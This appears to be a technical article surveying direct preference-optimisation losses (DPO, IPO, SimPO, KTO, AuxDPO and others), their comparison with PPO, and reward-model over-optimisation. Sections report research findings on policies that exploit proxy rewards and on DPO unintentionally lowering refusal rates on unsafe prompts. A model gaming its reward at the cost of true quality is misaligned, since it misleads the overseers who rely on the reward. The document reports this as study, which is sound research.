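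Preference data often looks unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B but the dataset contains only one comparison between them, that comparison looks unanimous whichever answer won. A reward model is partly protected from this because, in practice, its scores stay finite and it underfits such data. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

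Their alternative starts from a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here y comes from the policy, y′ from whatever model produced the dataset's responses, and τ plays the role of β. The function Ψ determines how much a given chance of winning is worth. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO corresponds to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Raising an answer's chance of winning from 98% to 99% is then worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

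Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, so each percentage point is worth the same. The reward becomes a response's win rate against the model that produced the data, which can't exceed 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that a simple squared loss on recorded comparisons optimizes this objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The target is the difference between two responses' win rates, divided by τ. Suppose the model that generated the dataset produces only A and B, equally often, and A always beats B. A faces itself half the time, and each of those comparisons counts as half a win, so A's win rate is 3/4 and B's is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the target is 1/(2τ).

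With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The pair with log ratios of +2 and −3 has exactly that gap, so its IPO loss is zero and training stops changing it, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. If the gap grew to 8, IPO would reduce it toward 5.

The two losses also respond differently to disagreement. For a pair that many people compare, and whose gap the policy can set freely, these are the best gaps with β and τ both at 0.1:

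| Share who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on toy problems. In one, the policy consisted of a probability for each of three answers, and the data contained one comparison for each pair, all consistent with one order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the top answer at every penalty strength they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

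This confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how often the problem arises in language models. A real policy shares its weights across many thousands of prompts, and developers usually stop after one to three passes through the data, long before the gaps could grow without limit. The researchers mention early stopping as a remedy.

### One family of curves

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the DPO and IPO losses both have the form f(βρ), with a different f for each. Each f is a function statisticians already use to train yes/no classifiers. Any such function that slopes downward at zero gives a direct loss. The hinge loss, from support vector machines, gives a version of Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC).

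The table shows how strongly four of these losses widen the gap when β = 0.1, where u = βρ. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap. In this notation IPO's target gap is 1/β, or 10, so a β value from one paper can't be reused in another without checking the formula.

| Loss | f(u) | Gap −50 | Gap 0 | Gap 5 | Gap 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^−u) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
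| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (u − 1)² | 12 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The learning rate can absorb differences in overall size between the rows, so the changes within each row matter more. On the right, DPO's push fades, SLiC's stops and IPO's reverses. On the left, where the policy strongly contradicts the recorded choice, IPO pushes hardest, which gives a misclick a lot of influence. The Savage loss almost ignores such pairs. (Tang and colleagues describe their family as convex, but the Savage loss isn't.)

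Near the start of training, when the gap is small, the differences mostly disappear because any smooth f is approximately quadratic, like the IPO loss. Tang and colleagues show that the effective strength of β is then β·|f″(0)/f′(0)|. The ratio of derivatives is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so DPO with β = 0.1 starts out like IPO with β = 0.05, whose target gap is 20. Part of the reason IPO stopped at a gap of 5 in the earlier example while DPO kept going is therefore the scale of the settings rather than the shape of the curve.

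Experiments by Tang and colleagues support this view. They trained summarization policies with six of these losses and many values of β, then used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the summaries. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. All six losses reached a similar best quality at similar KL divergences. The squared losses peaked at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. When PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again did about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

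That is good evidence that switching from DPO to IPO gains little once a developer has tuned β. However, it comes from a single task, and all six losses used the same log-ratio gap, which other methods change.

### Comparing the policy's own probabilities

A loss that measures progress from the reference policy can reach its minimum while the trained policy is still more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for IPO. Suppose the reference policy is about 3,000 times as likely to write the rejected response, a log difference of 8. If IPO's target is to reduce that difference by 5, the loss reaches zero at a difference of 3, where the policy is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response.

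Some methods therefore drop the reference policy and compare the policy's own probabilities. The original SLiC does this, as *3D-Properties* (2024) writes it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi(y_c \mid x) + \log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big) \;-\; \eta\log\pi(y_c \mid x)$$

The first term increases the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's until the gap reaches δ, then has no further effect. The second term, weighted by η, is ordinary imitation of the chosen response. It still applies after the gap reaches δ, and it prevents the policy from lowering the loss by making both responses unlikely.

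Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) keeps DPO's logistic curve but replaces each log ratio with the response's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens, and γ is an offset that serves the same purpose as the fixed offsets in reward-model losses. The loss does not use the starting model, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves from it.

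Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds a comparison to supervised training, so that one stage teaches the policy both to imitate good answers and to avoid bad ones. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_c \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_r/(1-p_r)}\right)$$

where λ sets the weight of the comparison. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds, which give the method its name.

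Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −120, while the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −70. SLiC compares the totals, which favour the rejected response by 50, so the penalty is large. With δ = 1, its first term is 51. SimPO compares the averages per token, −1.2 and −1.4, which favour the chosen response. With β = 2 and γ = 1, its loss is 1.04, because the chosen response's lead, 0.4 after multiplying by β, is still smaller than γ. For ORPO, the geometric means of the token probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, and the loss is 1.2 for imitating the chosen response plus 0.56λ for the comparison.

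### Learning from single yes/no labels

Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down usually see one response, so their feedback contains no pairs. DPO's derivation relies on pairs because it writes the reward as β times the log ratio plus β log Z(x), and the second term cancels only when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A loss for single labels therefore needs another baseline to compare the implicit reward with.

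Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses a reference point z. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes its loss as a weight times one minus a measure of how much a response is worth. Written out for the two labels, with ℓ for the response's log ratio, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{good}} = w_{\mathrm{good}}\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\ell - z))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bad}} = w_{\mathrm{bad}}\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z-\ell))\big)$$

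The reference point, z, is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log ratio of their probabilities over the policy's own responses. Training pushes the log ratio of a good response above z and that of a bad response below it. KTO estimates z from each batch with little computation, by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

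With β = 0.1, z = 1 and both weights at 1, a good response with a log ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475, and a bad one with a log ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.40. Separate weights let developers correct for unbalanced data. If a chatbot has received 1,000 thumbs up and 9,000 thumbs down, a weight of 9 on the good labels and 1 on the bad ones gives the two groups equal total weight. Developers can also weight bad labels more heavily if preventing harmful answers matters more than encouraging good ones.

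KTO's name refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before, and KTO's curve likewise flattens in both directions. A good response with a log ratio of −49 receives less than 3% of the maximum push. This flattening protects the policy from wrong labels, as the Savage loss does, but KTO therefore makes little use of good responses that have become very unlikely under the policy.

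Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier. It is the policy's counterpart to the reward models that Sun and colleagues trained on separate winners and losers. For a good response with implicit reward a and a bad one with implicit reward b, the two losses are −log σ(a − δ) and −log σ(δ − b), where δ is a shift. Adding them gives

$$\log\big(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{\delta-a} + e^{b-\delta}\big)$$

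The DPO loss for the same two responses is log(1 + e^(b−a)), so BCO's total is always higher, and lowering it far enough forces the DPO loss down too. The sum of the two extra terms is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. BCO therefore sets δ to the midpoint between the running averages of the good and bad responses' implicit rewards. With a = 0.2 and b = −0.3, the values from the DPO example, δ is −0.05 and BCO's total is 1.15, while the DPO loss is 0.47.

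The bound covers any pair of good and bad responses, even if they answer different prompts. But a single shift for all prompts can't replace a separate log Z(x) for each one. If users reject most answers to hard questions and accept most answers to easy ones, a policy can lower either of these losses partly by separating easy questions from hard ones, without learning which answer to a given question is better.

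### What each loss asserts

In *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) compare pairwise losses by translating them into statements. They say a model "accepts" a response if the response's probability exceeds some threshold, and treat that probability as the chance that the statement "the model accepts this response" is true. Multiplying two probabilities then becomes "and", and subtracting a probability from 1 becomes "not".

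The simplest case is Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which applies DPO's logistic curve to the logarithm of π(y_c)/π(y_r). Its core statement is that if the model accepts the rejected response, it also accepts the chosen one. ORPO has the same core statement, although its formula looks quite different. CPO counts every case in which the model accepts at least one response, while ORPO counts only those in which it accepts exactly one.

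This distinction matters only when a developer uses per-token averages, as in the example with means of 0.30 and 0.25. The probability p of a whole response is so small that 1 − p is practically 1, so the odds practically equal the probability and the two losses have nearly the same comparison term.

For DPO, the translation gives two statements:

- If the reference policy accepts the chosen response and the model accepts the rejected one, the model must accept the chosen one too.
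- If the reference policy accepts the chosen response but not the rejected one, the model must not accept the rejected one.

Neither statement requires anything if the reference policy doesn't accept the chosen response, which is when a correction would be most useful. The loss formula has the same property, since for a given policy the DPO loss is lower if the reference policy favoured the rejected response. Richardson and colleagues find DPO's conditions hard to justify from first principles.

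IPO has the same logical structure as DPO, and SLiC without its imitation term has the same structure as CPO, because changing the curve doesn't change the logical statements. In this analysis, SimPO is also equivalent to DPO with an artificial reference policy that always favours the chosen response by a factor of e^γ. The analysis leaves out imitation terms and the choice of curve, so two losses with the same logic can still train a model differently. It also treats acceptance of each response as an independent event, although a policy's probabilities must add up to one.

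Richardson and colleagues calculate that varying DPO's structure can define up to 4.3 billion losses. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on each of four losses related to CPO. The best of the resulting models won 52% of its comparisons with the CPO-trained model, and the other three won 46% to 49%. One of the four won 58% on one part of the test data and 35% on another. The differences are small and depend on the data, so they give no strong reason to expect a much better loss among the billions.

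### What open models use

The first report on OLMo, a fully open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes plain DPO with β = 0.1 (*OLMo*, 2024). Later that year, the institute compared alternatives. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports trying DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO, and only the last improved on the starting checkpoint overall. It divides each log ratio by the length of the response:

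$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Length-normalized DPO keeps DPO's reference policy but divides each response's log ratio by its length, as in SimPO's averaging. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* uses this loss with β = 5 for its OLMo 2 experiments. Because of the division by length, this setting gives the log ratio of a 50-token response the same weight as standard DPO with the usual β = 0.1, and that of a 500-token response a tenth of the weight.

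*Olmo 3* (2025) describes DPO as the middle stage for the institute's reasoning models, between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Its developers chose DPO because further supervised training on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made their model worse. But the model improved when they used the same kind of responses as the chosen half of each pair, with rejected responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised training.

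No judge compared these responses. The Bradley–Terry reward for such data is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so under plain DPO the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{32B}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{0.6B}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Imitation would pull the policy toward everything the strong model does. This formula favours only what the strong model does more often than the weak one, because behaviour the two share cancels out. That fits the finding that the pairs helped where imitation hurt. Differences in style and length don't cancel, though.

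The developers used 200,000 prompts for these pairs and trained for one pass because they had found that stopping early was important. For their non-reasoning model, they added pairs labeled by an AI judge, and the two kinds of data improved different things. Doing the same for the reasoning model was hard because judge-based labeling needs responses from many different models, and few open models showed their reasoning.

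Plain DPO remains a common baseline in research. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the standard loss fixed so that any improvement must come from the choice and proportions of training pairs.

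## Do direct losses and reward models lead to the same policy?

DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model start from the same KL-penalised objective, so one might expect them to produce the same policy. In theory they do, under these conditions:

- The policy can represent any distribution over responses, and the reward model can represent the true reward.
- Training finds the exact optimum.
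- The comparisons are numerous and varied enough to determine the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt.

If judges choose among the four answers rated 5, 4, 4 and 1 exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, both methods with β = 1 give answer A the same 57% probability. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for reward models and policies that can express the same set of reward functions.

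Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the reference policy must also be good enough, because if it favours the worse answer strongly enough, the best policy under the KL penalty still favours that answer. Both methods share this weakness, because with enough judgments that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at the same policy.

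### When the policy cannot express the reward

A language model has billions of weights but far more possible responses, so it can't set each response's probability independently. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no setting of the weights gives implicit rewards that match the true ones, DPO finds the closest match, weighting each pair by how often judges compared it. A Bradley–Terry reward model does the same when no set of scores can fit the judges' choices, whereas here a perfect set of scores exists but the policy can't express it.

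Their example has three answers, with rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst answers are proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the middle answer more likely and the best one less likely.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst answers. The middle one wins 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a reward difference of 1. To match that rate with β = 1, DPO has to raise θ to 1, which makes the best answer rare. The expected reward falls, even though the supply of comparisons is unlimited and the verdicts contain only the randomness that Bradley–Terry assumes.

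| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs middle–worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

The reward model has a separate score for each answer, so it can recover all three rewards even if some pairs are rare. Reinforcement learning then searches the same limited set of policies for the one that does best on the whole objective. DPO instead fits its policy to the comparisons in the dataset.

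Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that many reward functions lead to the same policy when the policy stays near its starting point. In the example, adding 1.5 to the rewards of both the best and middle answers makes no difference there, because θ can only trade those two against each other. AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ to absorb this irrelevant part of the reward:

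$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho + \delta_c - \delta_r\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\|\,\text{average of } \delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big\|^2$$

As before, ρ is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log ratios. The first term is the DPO loss with the extra numbers added to the margin. The second term, averaged over all responses in the dataset, penalises any δ that would change the optimal policy under reinforcement learning. In the example, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 regardless of the mix of pairs, which gives an expected reward of 2.20. This moves θ in the right direction but not as far as the reinforcement learning optimum, since the theory guarantees agreement only when β is large.

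An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro's exam questions correctly before training on UltraFeedback. After training, it scored 39.3% with AuxDPO, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. The reported comparisons are all with other direct losses, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap with reinforcement learning on a language model.

### A weak reward model or a weak policy

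Reward models can also be limited by their size. InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which method produces the better policy when data is unlimited and optimisation is exact. The answer depends on which model is too weak. They judge a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

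| Able to represent its target | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward model and policy | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Reward model only | Reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better |
| Policy only | DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning, sometimes better |
| Neither | Either can win |

If neither the policy nor the reward model is adequate but both can express the same reward functions, DPO and training with a reward model perform equally well. Online DPO can then outperform both. It applies the DPO loss to new pairs that the current policy generates during training, whereas offline DPO uses a fixed dataset. In this analysis, the true judge labels the new pairs, so online DPO has information that the other methods lack. Even so, it can't always fix DPO's shortfall when only the policy is too weak.

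With limited data, a separate reward model may also be easier to learn than a policy. The reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are. The policy's learning target therefore depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can learn more accurately than DPO from the same number of comparisons. Their task has two-token answers, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall to about k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about a fourteenth of DPO's, ignoring constants.

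The practical significance is less clear. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only beyond roughly d² comparisons, a million in this example. The reward model's low error also requires a slow search for the right features. For the faster method, the error guarantee is √(k log(d)/n), or 0.008 with a million comparisons, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The proof therefore does not show an advantage for a reward model trained with the faster method at that scale.

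Small experiments fit the general pattern. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, reinforcement learning on the true reward did better than DPO. When they instead trained only the reward model's last layers, DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model ranked answers better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

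### Preferred answers that become less likely

As DPO's loss falls, the preferred answer can become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with one prompt and one-token answers. They trained models with DPO to prefer one word over another and recorded the largest drop in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

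| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last case is harmless because the probability went to answers with the same meaning, whereas in the other cases some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

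The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector h, and each token has its own vector W. A token's score is the product W·h, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. A DPO step moves h in the direction W(chosen) − W(rejected). In a made-up two-dimensional example, the first dimension measures how negative a word is, and the token vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", h moves in the direction (−1, 1). One such step changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains most, because "No" differs from "Never" mainly in being less negative. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the preferred word's score, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

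Longer answers add a similar effect through the hidden vectors at each token. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

H_c is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs that differed in score, and the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The amount of text that differed between the answers did not predict these drops in probability.

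The most worrying result came from safety training, where DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labeled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal to favor another, and probability moved to answers that complied.

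Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding an imitation term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, though refusals rose less. Human-labeled pairs from a varied set of models did not cause this problem. Pairs of similar answers also produce weak updates in reward models, but a reward model's mistake in comparing two refusals doesn't directly make a harmful answer more likely.

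The researchers expect displacement to be harmless in much ordinary training, since DPO often improves general instruction following.

### Fixed answers and fresh ones

A fixed dataset also leaves most responses uncompared. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with a preferred answer, a rejected answer and a third answer that the reference policy never produces. A policy that gives them probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90%, respectively, minimizes the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't arrive at this policy, because the penalty for an answer that the reference policy never produces is infinite. Real reference policies give every response some probability, so the penalty is finite in practice. But reinforcement learning still applies it to whatever the policy generates, while DPO uses only the answers in its dataset.

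Fresh answers should help, then, but it is not obvious why a learned reward model should label them. It is trained on the same comparisons as DPO, so it can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout to rule out differences between optimisers. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as offline DPO and was trained on the same comparisons.

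Online training won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed about the same with fewer comparisons, and a second pass of offline DPO did not close it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that more generated pairs simply make optimisation easier.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. In their account, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and the second stage searches only among policies that do well by that rule, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. As evidence, they report that reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a larger one.

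They also tested tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. Online training added at most about one point with two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward counted words shared with a human-written summary. Both results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. In the second test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help because it had no access to the human-written summary.

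### Head-to-head experiments

The best-known comparison is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. For each of five datasets, the researchers trained one policy with DPO and one with PPO, both starting from a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons they used for DPO.

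PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, but the gap across 11 benchmarks was only 0.7 points on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data made a much bigger difference. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting model. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one only raised PPO's average on the best dataset from 62.2 to 62.8.

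*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, finds no consistent winner. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on two datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and had GPT-5.2 compare the trained models with the model before preference training. HH-RLHF contains human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on the questions in AlpacaEval 2.0. RLOO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that compare several answers to the same prompt.

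| Method | Answers used in training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| IPO | Fixed | 84.5% | 72.8% |
| Online DPO | Fresh | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| Online IPO | Fresh | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| PPO | Fresh | 80.9% | 72.5% |
| RLOO | Fresh | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| GRPO | Fresh | 81.6% | 74.2% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs on HH-RLHF (up to 3 points) or the standard errors on AlpacaEval (about 1.6 points). Online DPO did not show the large advantage that Swamy and colleagues found. The two studies differ in task, model and tuning, so a large benefit from fresh answers in summarization may not carry over to general chat. By contrast, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that DPO repeated on fresh answers consistently beat the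 offline version, and that a separate preference model classified generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit one.

Which method does better also depends on how far training moves the policy from the reference. When He and colleagues let DPO move the policy further, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, but its win rate peaked and then fell. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range they tested. Before DPO's win rate declined, it was higher than GRPO's at similar KL divergences. A comparison at a single setting could therefore favor either method.

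Models trained with different methods can score similarly but differ internally. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, Qwen3 4B scored 7.35 out of 10 before training, 7.39 after DPO and 7.37 after PPO. Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors distinguished preferred from rejected answers less well after DPO than before, and about as well after PPO. ORPO damaged two of the models badly, lowering the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 2.12. The methods used different versions of the training data, which may explain some of these differences.

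### The case for direct losses

DPO is much cheaper than PPO. PPO needs a reward model and usually another network that estimates expected rewards, and the policy has to generate answers throughout training, which is slow. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, puts PPO's training cost at four to eight times DPO's. It recommends DPO when the preference data are high-quality and varied, and PPO when they cover too few kinds of response. Given Ivison and colleagues' results, choosing DPO is reasonable for many developers, because the money saved on training could pay for better comparisons.

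DPO also avoids one source of instability, a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes. In He and colleagues' experiments, online methods that moved far from the reference policy disagreed with held-out human choices more often than they agreed. The learned reward causes this disagreement, so switching from PPO to online DPO with the same reward model doesn't remove it.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of training, as Olmo 3's developers did one after the other. He and colleagues do both at once in Ultra-DPO, which keeps the DPO loss on human comparisons and adds an update on fresh answers. The policy writes several answers to a prompt and scores each by its own implicit reward:

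$$A(y) = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \text{average over the sampled answers}$$

The update makes answers with above-average scores more likely, subject to a KL penalty of strength β₂. The reward and the penalty depend on the same log ratio, so they cancel when β₁ = β₂. When β₂ is smaller than β₁, the policy moves further in the direction the human comparisons already pushed it. When β₂ was close to zero, the policy drifted a long way and its win rate fell.

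With suitable settings, Ultra-DPO won 87.8% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 78.4% on UltraFeedback, more than any other method in the table. Trained on half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, it still beat every other method trained on all of them. Ultra-DPO has no separate reward model, so these gains can't come from a reward model being easier to learn than a policy. Fresh answers were useful here even with the policy's own less accurate implicit reward, as long as training continued on the human comparisons.

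## How are rewards rescaled before reinforcement learning uses them?

Developers usually transform a reward model's scores before using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. The size of a reward helps determine the size of the update, but the scores have an arbitrary zero point and a scale that depends partly on how long the developer trained the reward model. Very high scores are also often the least reliable.

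### Over-optimisation

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a policy that maximises the proxy eventually gets worse by human standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for human judgments by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

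The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. With constants a and b that depend on the reward model, the gains in gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first formula applies when the reward model picks the best of n answers, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best of n works best at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers, and at d = 4 the chosen answers are no better than the policy's average answer.

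Random errors explain only part of this. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average. But higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues point out that the fall requires a different kind of error. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers tend to be better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones.

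A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score for a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the formula fitted the peak gold scores well. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy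 reward model, however, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

Direct losses have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form fits both direct losses and reinforcement learning.

### Centring, scaling and flattening

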